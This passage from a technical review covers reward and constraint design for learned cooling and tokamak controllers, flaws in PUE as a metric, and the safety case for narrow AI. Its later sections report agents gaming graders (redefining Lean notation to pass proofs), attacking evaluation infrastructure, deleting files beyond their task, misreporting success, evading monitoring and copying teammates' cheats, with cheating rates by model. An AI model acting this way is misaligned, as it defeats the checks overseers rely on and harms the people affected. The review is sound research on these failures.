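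where π is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at time *t*, $c_{i,t}$ a cost such as an hour spent above a temperature limit, and $d_i$ the total cost allowed. The Lagrangian method turns this back into a single score by giving each cost a price $\lambda_i$, called a multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \sum_i \lambda_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_{i,t}\Big] - d_i\Big).$$

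The policy learns to maximize this score while the training program adjusts the prices. If the policy exceeds a bound, the price of that cost rises, and if it stays below the bound, the price falls, though never below zero:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(C_i - d_i)\big),$$

where $C_i$ is the policy's current total cost and η the step size.

To see how these methods differ, suppose that a cooling plant has a temperature limit, and that exceeding it saves $2 of electricity an hour during 8,000 ordinary hours of the year, $6 an hour during 700 warm hours, and $20 an hour during the 60 hottest hours.

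| Rule | Hours above the limit | Electricity saved |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8,760 | $21,400 |
| Penalty of $5 an hour | 760 | $5,400 |
| Penalty of $10 an hour | 60 | $1,200 |
| Penalty of $25 an hour | 0 | $0 |
| At most 60 hours a year | 60 | $1,200 |
| Safety layer that blocks violations | 0 | $0 |

With a penalty of $5, the controller gains $1 for every warm hour it spends above the limit and $15 for every hot hour. The penalty works in ordinary weather but fails on the hottest days, when the equipment probably has the least margin. A penalty of $25 prevents every violation until a price spike makes one worth $30.

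The Lagrangian method would find a suitable price by itself. If λ starts at $5, the controller spends 760 hours above the limit, which is 700 more than the bound allows. With a step size of 0.01, λ rises by $7 to $12. At that price only the 60 hottest hours are worth a violation, so the controller meets the bound exactly and λ stops changing. The controller breaks the limit too often while λ is too low, so engineers would want to train it in a simulator.

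An average bound also does not restrict when the violations occur. Here they all fall in the hottest hours, perhaps on three consecutive days. A bound on the average temperature would be even looser, since a room that spends half its time at 22 °C and half at 32 °C averages 27 °C.

A safety layer is a separate program between the controller and the equipment. It rejects or changes a forbidden action, regardless of the reward the action would earn. It can enforce a limit on a setting, such as a pump's speed, with certainty. A limit on a result, such as the water temperature in an hour, is harder to enforce because the result also depends on the weather and demand. The layer has to rely on a prediction or react after the limit has been crossed.

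The heating network combines several of these methods. The reward penalizes short engine runs, and a mask removes the option of stopping an engine in the first three hours of a run. If the buffer tank's temperature leaves its permitted range, the plant's older rule-based controller takes over until the temperature recovers.

### Power usage effectiveness

Constraints don't help if the main objective measures the wrong thing. Data center operators often judge cooling by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power use divided by the power used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1, the computing equipment would use all the power.

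The servers' internal fans count as computing equipment. Warmer supply air reduces the cooling plant's work but makes those fans run faster, so it moves power from the part of the ratio counted as waste to the part counted as useful. The figures below are illustrative and assume that cooling is the only overhead.

| | Cooler air | Warmer air |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, without fans (kW) | 950 | 950 |
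| Server fans (kW) | 50 | 130 |
| Cooling plant (kW) | 300 | 240 |
| Total (kW) | 1,300 | 1,320 |
| PUE | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Total divided by computing without fans | 1.37 | 1.39 |

PUE improves although the site uses 20 kW more to do the same work. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so the fans would need to turn only about 38% faster to account for their extra power. Counting fans as overhead, as in the last row, ranks the two settings correctly.

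ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, guidance from the US government's energy-efficiency program, gives a similar example. An operator raises the air temperature from 79 to 84 °F. Cooling energy falls by 10%, but the computing equipment uses 20% more energy, so total energy use rises by 8%. If cooling is the only overhead, those percentages imply that PUE improves from 1.67 to 1.50. The guidance recommends warm air, up to about 80 °F, and warns that higher temperatures may improve PUE while raising the energy bill.

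Jon Summers of Research Institutes of Sweden, quoted in the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, makes the same criticism of PUE. His research suggests that servers in warmer air use more energy for the same calculations, partly because of their fans and partly because warm chips leak more current. The leakage matters for liquid cooling too. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) estimates from measurements on a GPU server that power rises by about 0.28% for each extra degree Celsius of water temperature, or 2.8 kW for a computing load of 1,000 kW. Once an extra degree saves less than 2.8 kW on cooling, total power starts to rise while PUE keeps improving. The paper finds this pattern in its model of a whole data center.

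Warmer air can still be the right choice. In *The global energy impact of raising the space temperature*, Zhang, Li and Wang estimate that running data centers at 41 °C could save up to 56% of cooling energy by using outside air. They also set targets for servers that would tolerate the heat without using much more power.

PUE can also get worse when a site becomes more efficient, as *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) points out. If the site in the example switched off 100 kW of idle servers without changing its cooling, total power would fall from 1,300 to 1,200 kW, but PUE would rise from 1.30 to 1.33. PUE also doesn't count water use, and *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025) notes that evaporative cooling can improve PUE by using more water.

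Rewarding an optimizer for low PUE would therefore favor warming the air too much, and would not reward saving water or the electricity used for computing. A better objective is total energy for a given amount of computing, with a separate limit or price for water.

### Google's data centers, 2016 and 2018

Google's first learned cooling system used one group of neural networks to predict average future PUE from sensor data, and two other groups to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour (Evans and Gao, 2016, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*). The system used the temperature and pressure predictions to check that its recommendations would stay within operating limits.

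In a live test, PUE fell when operators switched on the recommendations and rose again when they switched them off. Cooling energy fell by 40%, and the PUE overhead (the part above 1) by 15%. For a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would give a PUE of about 1.10 and reduce total power by 1.6%. Evans and Gao don't report whether the servers' own power changed. The temperature limit would have restricted any shift of cooling work to the server fans, so most of the saving was probably real, but total power would have been more convincing evidence than PUE.

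Two years later, Google let a successor control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it predicted how different actions would affect energy consumption and chose the best one that met its safety constraints. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight protections. The system discarded actions about which it had low confidence. It checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checked it again. If the system broke a limit, it handed over smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could take control at any time. Google also kept it within a narrower operating range than necessary, giving up some savings for safety.

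Gamble and Gao report savings of about 30%, up from 12% when direct control began. They measured these in kilowatts per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removal. This measure avoids PUE's problem with server fans, but it can improve when a plant cools more than necessary. A plant that delivers 1,000 tons at 0.60 kW per ton uses 600 kW, while one that delivers 1,200 tons at 0.55 uses 660 kW and looks more efficient. The controller's objective was to minimize energy consumption, which did not directly reward extra cooling. A greater weakness is that Gamble and Gao compared the results with the site's past performance, so differences in weather, load or equipment could have affected the comparison.

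*Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that learned to regulate temperature and airflow safely on a large Google server floor within a few hours.

### Trials on two commercial cooling systems

Better evidence comes from two three-month trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a company that supplies building controls. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller on two cooling plants, one at a university campus and one in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

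The learned controller used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Those rules were a reasonably strong baseline, because engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings for the trials. Savings were largest in cool weather and at low load, when the plant had spare capacity and the controller had more choices.

#### Choosing an action

The reward was the negative of the energy that the cooling plant used in each five-minute step. The controller also had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Luo and colleagues considered penalties for exceeding the sensor limits but found it very hard to get suitable values from the people who ran the buildings. They couldn't guarantee those limits either, since future readings depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building. They chose a filter instead:

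1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the action constraints.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict energy use and each constrained sensor reading over the next 15 minutes.
3. Discard a combination if the average prediction plus the standard deviation of the ten predictions exceeds a limit.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar allowance for disagreement between the networks.

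With a limit of 45 °F, for example, the filter keeps an action with an average prediction of 44.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but discards one with an average of 44.6 and the same standard deviation. For lower limits, the calculation is reversed. If the errors were normally distributed and the networks' disagreement measured them correctly, an action on the boundary would still break the limit about 16% of the time. In 5% of steps, the controller also explored promising actions that the networks disagreed about, to gather varied training data.

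The learned controller stayed within the sensor limits about as often as Trane's rules did. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change any action. If the learned controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, control switched to Trane's rules.

#### Practical troubles

The historical data came from fixed rules that had made nearly the same choices in the same conditions. Networks trained on those data predicted energy use well, but their predictions barely depended on the controller's actions, so they were useless for choosing between actions. Ordinary accuracy tests didn't reveal this, so Luo and colleagues wrote tests of cause and effect, such as whether predicted energy rose when too many chillers ran at low load. They improved the results by giving the networks fewer inputs, and later by training them only on data from the learned controller,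 even though the old rules had produced about ten times as much.

Specifying the constraints took a lot of work. Building managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation but had never had to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that were routine under Trane's rules. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax these limits. That was reasonable in these cases, but relaxing limits when they obstruct an optimizer could also remove a protection that somebody needed.

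Sensors also drifted. The chilled-water temperature limit applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, but each chiller controlled its temperature using its own sensor, which in some cases read 2 °F higher. To supply the warmest water allowed, the learned controller set such a chiller to 47 °F, so the main sensor read 45 °F, exactly the limit.

Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor is accurate. If the sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water is at 47 °F and exceeds the limit even though the reading does not. The controller would behave the same way in both cases, but an independent thermometer would distinguish them.

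The reward has a boundary like the one in PUE, because it counts only the energy used by the plant that chills the water. Warmer water saves energy there, but the fans that blow air through the building may have to run harder, and the reward leaves out their electricity. The limit on water temperature restricts this effect. Metering the whole building would show whether extra fan energy had offset any of the saving.

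### A factory where the simulated gain disappeared

Luo and colleagues trained their controller on data from real buildings because they had no accurate simulator. The controller for the factory heating network trained in a simulator. Its total reward there, the negative sum of monetary costs and penalties, was −1,345, compared with −1,839 for the existing rules, so its sum was about 27% smaller. But in a three-day test on the real network, the controller scored −297 and the rules scored −95, so its sum was about three times as large as theirs.

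A reversal this large suggests that the simulator differed from the plant in ways that mattered, although the test lasted only three days and the starting conditions can't be set exactly on a real plant. Engineers had adjusted the simulator until its energy totals over two days were within 6% of the measured ones, but several parameters had ended at the edges of their permitted ranges. Totals can also match while the timing of individual events is wrong, and the controller's earnings depend heavily on running engines when electricity is expensive.

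The optimization didn't work, but the controller ran stably, apparently because of its safety measures. Its designers had restricted each machine to three choices, such as off and two temperature settings. Lademann and colleagues note that such restrictions make real operation more stable but may exclude the best strategy.

### Reward design for tokamaks

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine used in nuclear fusion research. Its magnetic fields hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks in a simulator, then used them to control TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The controller set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. In one experiment that changed the plasma's shape and position several times, its outline was off by an average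 of 0.75 cm, well within the goal of 2 cm.

The reward combined several targets, including the plasma's current, position and shape. The program converted the error on each target into a quality score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores, giving most weight to the worst one. If the simulation crossed an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, it stopped and the controller received a large negative reward.

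Degrave and colleagues also used the reward to keep the controller away from conditions that the simulator modeled poorly. For instance, a coil's power supply on the real machine could get stuck when the current changed direction. They penalized currents near zero, and the controller learned to pass through zero quickly. Such penalties help only with simulator errors that engineers already know about.

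One controller only had to maintain the plasma's position and current. It made the plasma rounder, which removed a vertical instability and made the task easier. This was a sensible solution to the stated problem, but a physicist who wanted to study elongated plasma would have considered it a failure and needed to add elongation to the reward.

The large negative reward doesn't guarantee safety. Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers may still lose the plasma in a disruption, and that a machine that can't tolerate disruptions needs a separate protection layer, such as a simpler backup controller.

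#### A more exact reward

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tried to improve accuracy by changing the reward. Their quality score for an error *e* works out as

$$q(e) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{2}{1 + 19^{(e-g)/(b-g)}}\right),$$

where *g* is a good error, which scores 1, and *b* a bad one, which scores 0.1. The original settings were *g* = 0.5 cm and *b* = 5 cm. An error of 0.57 cm then scored 0.98, so the controller had almost nothing to gain from greater precision. With *g* = 0 and *b* = 2.5 cm, the same error scores only 0.68, and an error of 0.20 cm scores 0.88. On a simple task in the simulator, this change cut the average error in the plasma's shape from 0.57 to 0.20 cm.

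The stricter reward failed on a harder task, in which the controller had to bring two special points in the magnetic field close together. Controllers trained on it from the start rarely found the right configuration, because almost everything they tried scored close to zero. Training with the original reward and then switching to the stricter one worked much better. It reduced the average error in the points' positions from 0.67 to 0.29 cm, while extra training without the switch reduced it only to 0.54 cm.

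The formula for combining the scores can also create a false incentive. For equally weighted scores $x_i$ it is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i e^{\alpha x_i}},$$

where a more negative α puts more weight on the worst score. With α = −5, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.328. If the better score rises to 1.0, the reward *falls* to 0.321, because the perfect score now gets less weight in the average. In general, improving an aim lowers the reward if its score is already more than 1/|α| above the combined value. The effect is small here and may never have influenced a real controller, but it shows how a formula that looks like a reasonable average can penalize progress.

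#### Results on the machine

Tracey and colleagues then tested the simple task on TCV:

| Controller | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated training, original reward | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated training, stricter reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The updated training helped in both settings. The stricter reward halved the error again in simulation but gave a larger error on the machine. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between the last two could be chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise controller may have performed less well there. They conclude that reducing the simulated error further would gain little until the simulator improves.

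In the harder task, the stricter reward cut the error on TCV from 3.66 to 1.74 cm. But the controller lost the plasma to a vertical instability 0.58 seconds after taking over, and the 1.74 cm error covers only the time before that failure.

Researchers have since applied learned magnetic control to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to the DIII-D tokamak, again with a controller trained in a simulator.

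### Why published plant cases show less gaming

None of these reports describes an exploit as blatant as a kernel that returns a stored answer. Learned controllers can game their objectives, as the simulated traffic controllers did when they parked cars on a slip road, so the difference must be due to something about real plants or about the reports.

One possible reason is that controllers get fewer trials. Half of a three-month trial gives a controller about 13,000 five-minute decisions, while AlphaChip needed hundreds of thousands of examples. But Luo and colleagues' controller searched a learned model intensively, comparing up to 100,000 candidates for each decision. Because of the optimizer's curse, the predicted saving for the chosen candidate would tend to be too high. Unlike a kernel search that relies on a faulty evaluator, the controller could correct such errors, because the plant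 measured the energy actually used and the networks trained on the new data every day.

Controllers also have less freedom. A cooling controller can choose a water temperature between 40 and 52 °F, but it can't rewrite the program that reads the electricity meter. The meter reading is also close to the figure of merit, so the proxy gap is smaller than with wirelength or instruction count. Hard limits exclude many of the extreme settings where a model is most likely to be wrong, and operators can switch the controller off if it behaves strangely.

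Under-reporting could also explain part of the difference, since companies choose which trials to publish. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, finds that real uses of reinforcement learning are rare and that few are well documented. Lademann and colleagues report that most studies of learned control for industrial energy systems don't go beyond simulation.

Gaming may also be harder to recognize in a plant. A reviewer can read a kernel's source code and see that it does no work, but a controller that appears to save 2% because of a badly calibrated sensor looks the same as one that really saves 2%. Luo and colleagues couldn't test which of their design changes had helped because the weather and load varied too much during the trials. Whether a behavior is called gaming also depends on who describes it. Luo and colleagues describe the chiller set to 47 °F as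 an optimization, and Degrave and colleagues describe the rounder plasma as an interesting behavior, but the maintainers of a software benchmark might have listed either one as a loophole.

The restricted actions and direct metering probably account for much of the difference, since they remove the routes that most kernel exploits used. The published evidence can't separate these causes from under-reporting, because none of the plant studies counts attempted exploits as Lin and colleagues did for SOL-ExecBench. Operators could help by publishing how often their safety layers reject or change an action, along with the action's predicted saving. Frequent rejections of actions with large predicted savings would suggest that the limits, more than the objective, prevent exploits.

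## What the evidence means for the safety case for narrow AI

The cooling controllers could choose only from a restricted set of actions, and they could not alter the meters that recorded the results. Some AI safety proposals would apply similar limits to AI as a whole. Developers would build strong systems for particular kinds of work instead of general agents, which can pursue goals in many domains with little supervision.

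### Proposals to do without general agents

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an alternative called comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and computing power. Drexler argues that a large enough collection of services could do whatever people want from a general AI, including developing new services, without any single system having long-term goals of its own.

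Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger lies in AI systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts protein structures is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but works in only one domain. Aguirre would permit tools like these, but would use limits on computing power and strict legal liability to stop companies from building systems that are strong in all three.

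*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no agency, which would learn to explain the world rather than act in it. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. The system could also estimate the risk of actions that other AI systems propose. Since it might know about every science, it is not narrow AI in the sense of a system for one task or domain.

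Chip placers, compiler policies and drag predictors are all services in Drexler's sense, and Aguirre's rules would presumably allow them. The engineering record is less informative about a Scientist AI, but it suggests one caution. If an engineer asks a Scientist AI to rate 10,000 designs and builds the highest-rated one, the engineer and the system together form an optimizer, and the optimizer's curse applies to the chosen design. Calibrated probabilities would reduce the problem, as confidence limits did for the airfoil surrogate, but only if they stay calibrated for unusual designs.

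### The premises, and the main dispute about them

None of these works sets out a formal safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for narrow AI that draws on what they have in common would rest on these premises:

- Limited scope: the system can work on only one kind of problem.
- Limited means of harm: it can affect the world only through a few channels, such as a design file or a temperature setting.
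- Checkable output: people can measure whether a result is what they wanted before they rely on it.

The premises support one another. If engineers could check every output perfectly, they would discard anything bad, and the system's scope would hardly matter. The system's limited scope and means should keep the damage small if those checks sometimes fail.

The main objection to the safety case for narrow AI is that an optimizer doesn't need general intelligence to exploit flaws in how it is scored. The evolved swimming creatures drew energy from integration errors, and the programs that designed mechanical parts filled them with checkerboard patterns, though neither had any general intelligence. Even a very narrow system can fail to produce what its users intended, and the fault can hurt people if the result goes into a processor, an aircraft or a power plant.

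A defender of narrow AI can accept this evidence, because the failures stayed within the task and involved no aims beyond the score. The program that produced a checkerboard pattern did not hide it from the engineer. Ordinary measurement was enough to find the failures. Users discovered the AI CUDA Engineer's false speedup by running the kernel, and full design flows revealed that chip layouts with short wires had poor timing.

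The objection is about defective products, while Drexler, Aguirre and Bengio worry chiefly about people losing control of AI. The reply is strong on loss of control. But evidence that a chip placer will stay under its operators' control does not show that its chips work, so a safety case has to state which harm it covers.

The weakest part of the reply is the claim about ordinary measurement, because the record includes only the failures that somebody has found. Agarwal and colleagues reported in September 2026 that wrong kernels were still passing KernelBench's correctness check on tasks with very small outputs, more than a year after METR began filtering out such tasks. Nobody knows how many similar faults remain in evaluators that fewer people use.

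### Generality or control

A very narrow program can do great harm if it controls something dangerous. The MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX had one function, to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty sensor readings activated it before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. MCAS did not learn or optimize anything, so the crashes are not evidence about gaming.

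The same point holds for learned controllers. A controller that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If one in 10,000 is seriously wrong, the controller makes about ten bad decisions a year. However general the controller is, that would be a nuisance if each bad decision wasted some electricity, and intolerable if each could burst a pipe.

Narrowness does affect what a system can do with the access it has. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The language model under test wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. The attempt failed and did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. By contrast, a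 chip placer given an impossible circuit can only produce bad layouts. Other general agents have done real harm while being tested. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies from supposedly secure test environments.

Even with general agents, some of the damage comes simply from what they have permission to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of compiled files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A ten-line cleanup script with the same permission could also have deleted it.

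User reports point in a similar direction, though weakly. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, and rated 3.4% of incidents as severe. Nobody verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a test that an agent quietly gamed.

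Harm therefore depends first on what the system controls, and generality increases the number of ways it can use that control. This weakens the premise that a narrow system has limited means, because limited scope does not guarantee limited means. Engineers have to limit the system's means separately, as they did in the cooling plants with safety layers that could override the controller.

### Whether measurement comes before harm

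Checkable output is the premise that the re-measured speedups seem to support best. Timing a kernel again takes seconds, and an engineer can do it before anyone uses the kernel. Other designs are harder to check in advance:

| Design | What engineers can measure before use | What may appear only in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel | Running time, and correctness on chosen inputs | Wrong answers on other inputs |
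| Chip layout | Estimated timing and power after routing | Faults in the manufactured chip |
| Stent | Simulated strain, and wear in laboratory tests | Durability in patients |
| Cooling controller | Predicted energy use and temperatures | Actual energy use and temperatures |

Measuring the cooling controller's figure of merit means running the plant, so any harm would happen during the measurement. Chips are easier to test, but a mistake that testing misses is expensive. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor, which had been on sale for over a year, divided certain numbers incorrectly. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Human engineers made that mistake, and the same limits on testing would apply to a learned optimizer's mistakes.

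Rare failures are especially hard to rule out by measurement. If a system makes *n* independent decisions without an accident, the highest accident probability *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Half of a three-month cooling trial gives about 13,000 decisions. Even with no accidents in that period, the true accident rate could be one in 4,300 decisions, or about 24 accidents a year. To show that accidents happen less than once in a million hours of operation, engineers would need about 340 years of accident-free running. They need other evidence for claims like this, such as an independent valve that opens regardless of what the controller does.

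Checks can fail even on mathematical proofs, where a computer can verify every step. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that wrote proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and a grader that searched each submission for forbidden commands. The grader's filter blocked only four commands. One agent found that it could use another, `local notation`, to change the meaning of the symbols in a theorem. If the equals sign, for example, stands for a relation that always holds, any equation is easy to prove. The text of the theorem stayed the same, so the grader accepted the result.

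The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The fault was in the grader's rules about what a submission may contain, not in the logic of proof checking. A person who read a few of the proofs would probably have noticed, but checkable output is most attractive when it saves people from reading everything.

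According to NIST, the US standards agency, a test score no longer measures what it should if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule and didn't understand what the evaluator wanted. A safety case can use the same standard for narrow optimizers, which have no understanding of intent.

The premise that engineers can check a narrow AI's output therefore holds only where they can measure the figure of merit easily, before any irreversible step, and with an instrument that the optimizer did not train or search against. Kernel speed often meets these conditions, but a plant's long-term safety does not.

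### When the narrow optimizer is a general language model

AlphaEvolve, the AI CUDA Engineer and most recent kernel-writing agents propose their designs with general language models. Their task is narrow, but the models can also write emails and break into servers. The exploits reflect this breadth. Writing a kernel that replaces Python's timing functions requires knowledge of Python that has nothing to do with GPU arithmetic, and a model trained only on kernel code might never have acquired it.

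The premise of limited scope therefore doesn't hold for the system, even though its assignment is narrow. This matters most if learning to game one evaluator changes how a model behaves on other tasks. That can't happen with a chip placer, because it does nothing outside chip design.

#### Does learned reward hacking spread?

A language model could learn something more portable than a particular exploit, namely to do whatever the grader seems to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this at Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the two agree, so the researchers had to create a disagreement:

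1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents which imply that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. Train the other on documents that imply the reverse.
3. Give both copies a coding task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. Compare how often each copy breaks the promise.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. A version from early in the run broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

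A second experiment used harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on. When the documents set users against developers and did not mention a grader, the gap changed little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

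Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The paper cites earlier findings that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave on unrelated prompts, and that inoculation prompting only partly prevents this. But the o3 versions were intermediate and never had safety training, so the results don't show how often a released model would break a promise.

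Other experiments also find that hacking can spread, though they differ on how far. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* uses 8,993 generated tasks that vary in how much harm a successful hack would do. After training on hacks that did minor harm, a model hacked far more often on tasks where the harm was serious. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, report that reinforcement learning can lead a model to pursue any displayed score at the expense of the real task, including in domains outside its training. Kernel-writing agents normally see such a score after every attempt.

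The effect also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, and the researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models usually don't carry the habit from one coding problem to the next. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore goes somewhat too far in calling reward hacking highly generalizable without distinguishing between models.

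Good behavior can also spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains. A developer might use such training to offset what a model learns from a leaky kernel benchmark, but this would need to be tested separately.

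The claim that ordinary measurement finds failures is much less secure for a general model than for a simulated wing. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study of four controlled environments with loopholes, warns that standard performance monitoring can miss when a model learns to exploit them. The score rises whether the model is getting better at the task or at the exploit. Anthropic also concedes, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment so severe.

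#### Cheating rates in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal explains that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The definition is broader than reward hacking on a kernel benchmark. Some of the rates that the two sources give are:

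| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, so the order of the best few models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also had a rate of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

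A developer can therefore reduce cheating a great deal by choosing a different model. This may not be enough for an optimizer that tries many candidates. If each of 100 attempts independently had a 0.8% chance of being an exploit, the search would still include at least one about 55% of the time. At 4.1%, it almost certainly would. (Rates on kernel tasks could be higher or lower than on Gray Swan's scenarios.)

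In AISI's cybersecurity tests, all five models sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suggests that training methods matter more. But NIST cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more on versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Asking the models in AISI's tests was not a reliable way to detect cheating, because they did not consistently admit to it. They also described it as wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning.

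Rates in everyday use appear to be lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%.

A reward hacking rate measured on single agents can be misleading for a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. The figure was 4% for agents whose record contained only legitimate work, according to Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026). When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Among agents later given a new problem and an empty record,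 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not.

Many kernel-writing systems reproduce these conditions by design, because their prompts include high-scoring programs from an archive of earlier attempts. If the evaluator misses an exploit, the program enters the archive marked as correct and with an excellent score, much like an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments. Selection alone would keep such a program, but imitation could also spread its method to candidates that do not descend from it, and perhaps to other tasks.

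The models again differed widely. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. The trials were programming exercises with a deliberately defective test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often cheating would begin in a group at work.

### What a revised safety case would include

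The premises need narrower claims, each with evidence of its own:

| Premise | Revised claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | The optimizer itself is narrow, not just its assignment | What the model was trained on, and its behavior on unrelated tasks before and after training |
| Limited means of harm | The optimizer cannot reach the evaluator, the network or the equipment except through channels that something else checks | A list of permitted actions, attempts to break the isolation, and a log of blocked actions |
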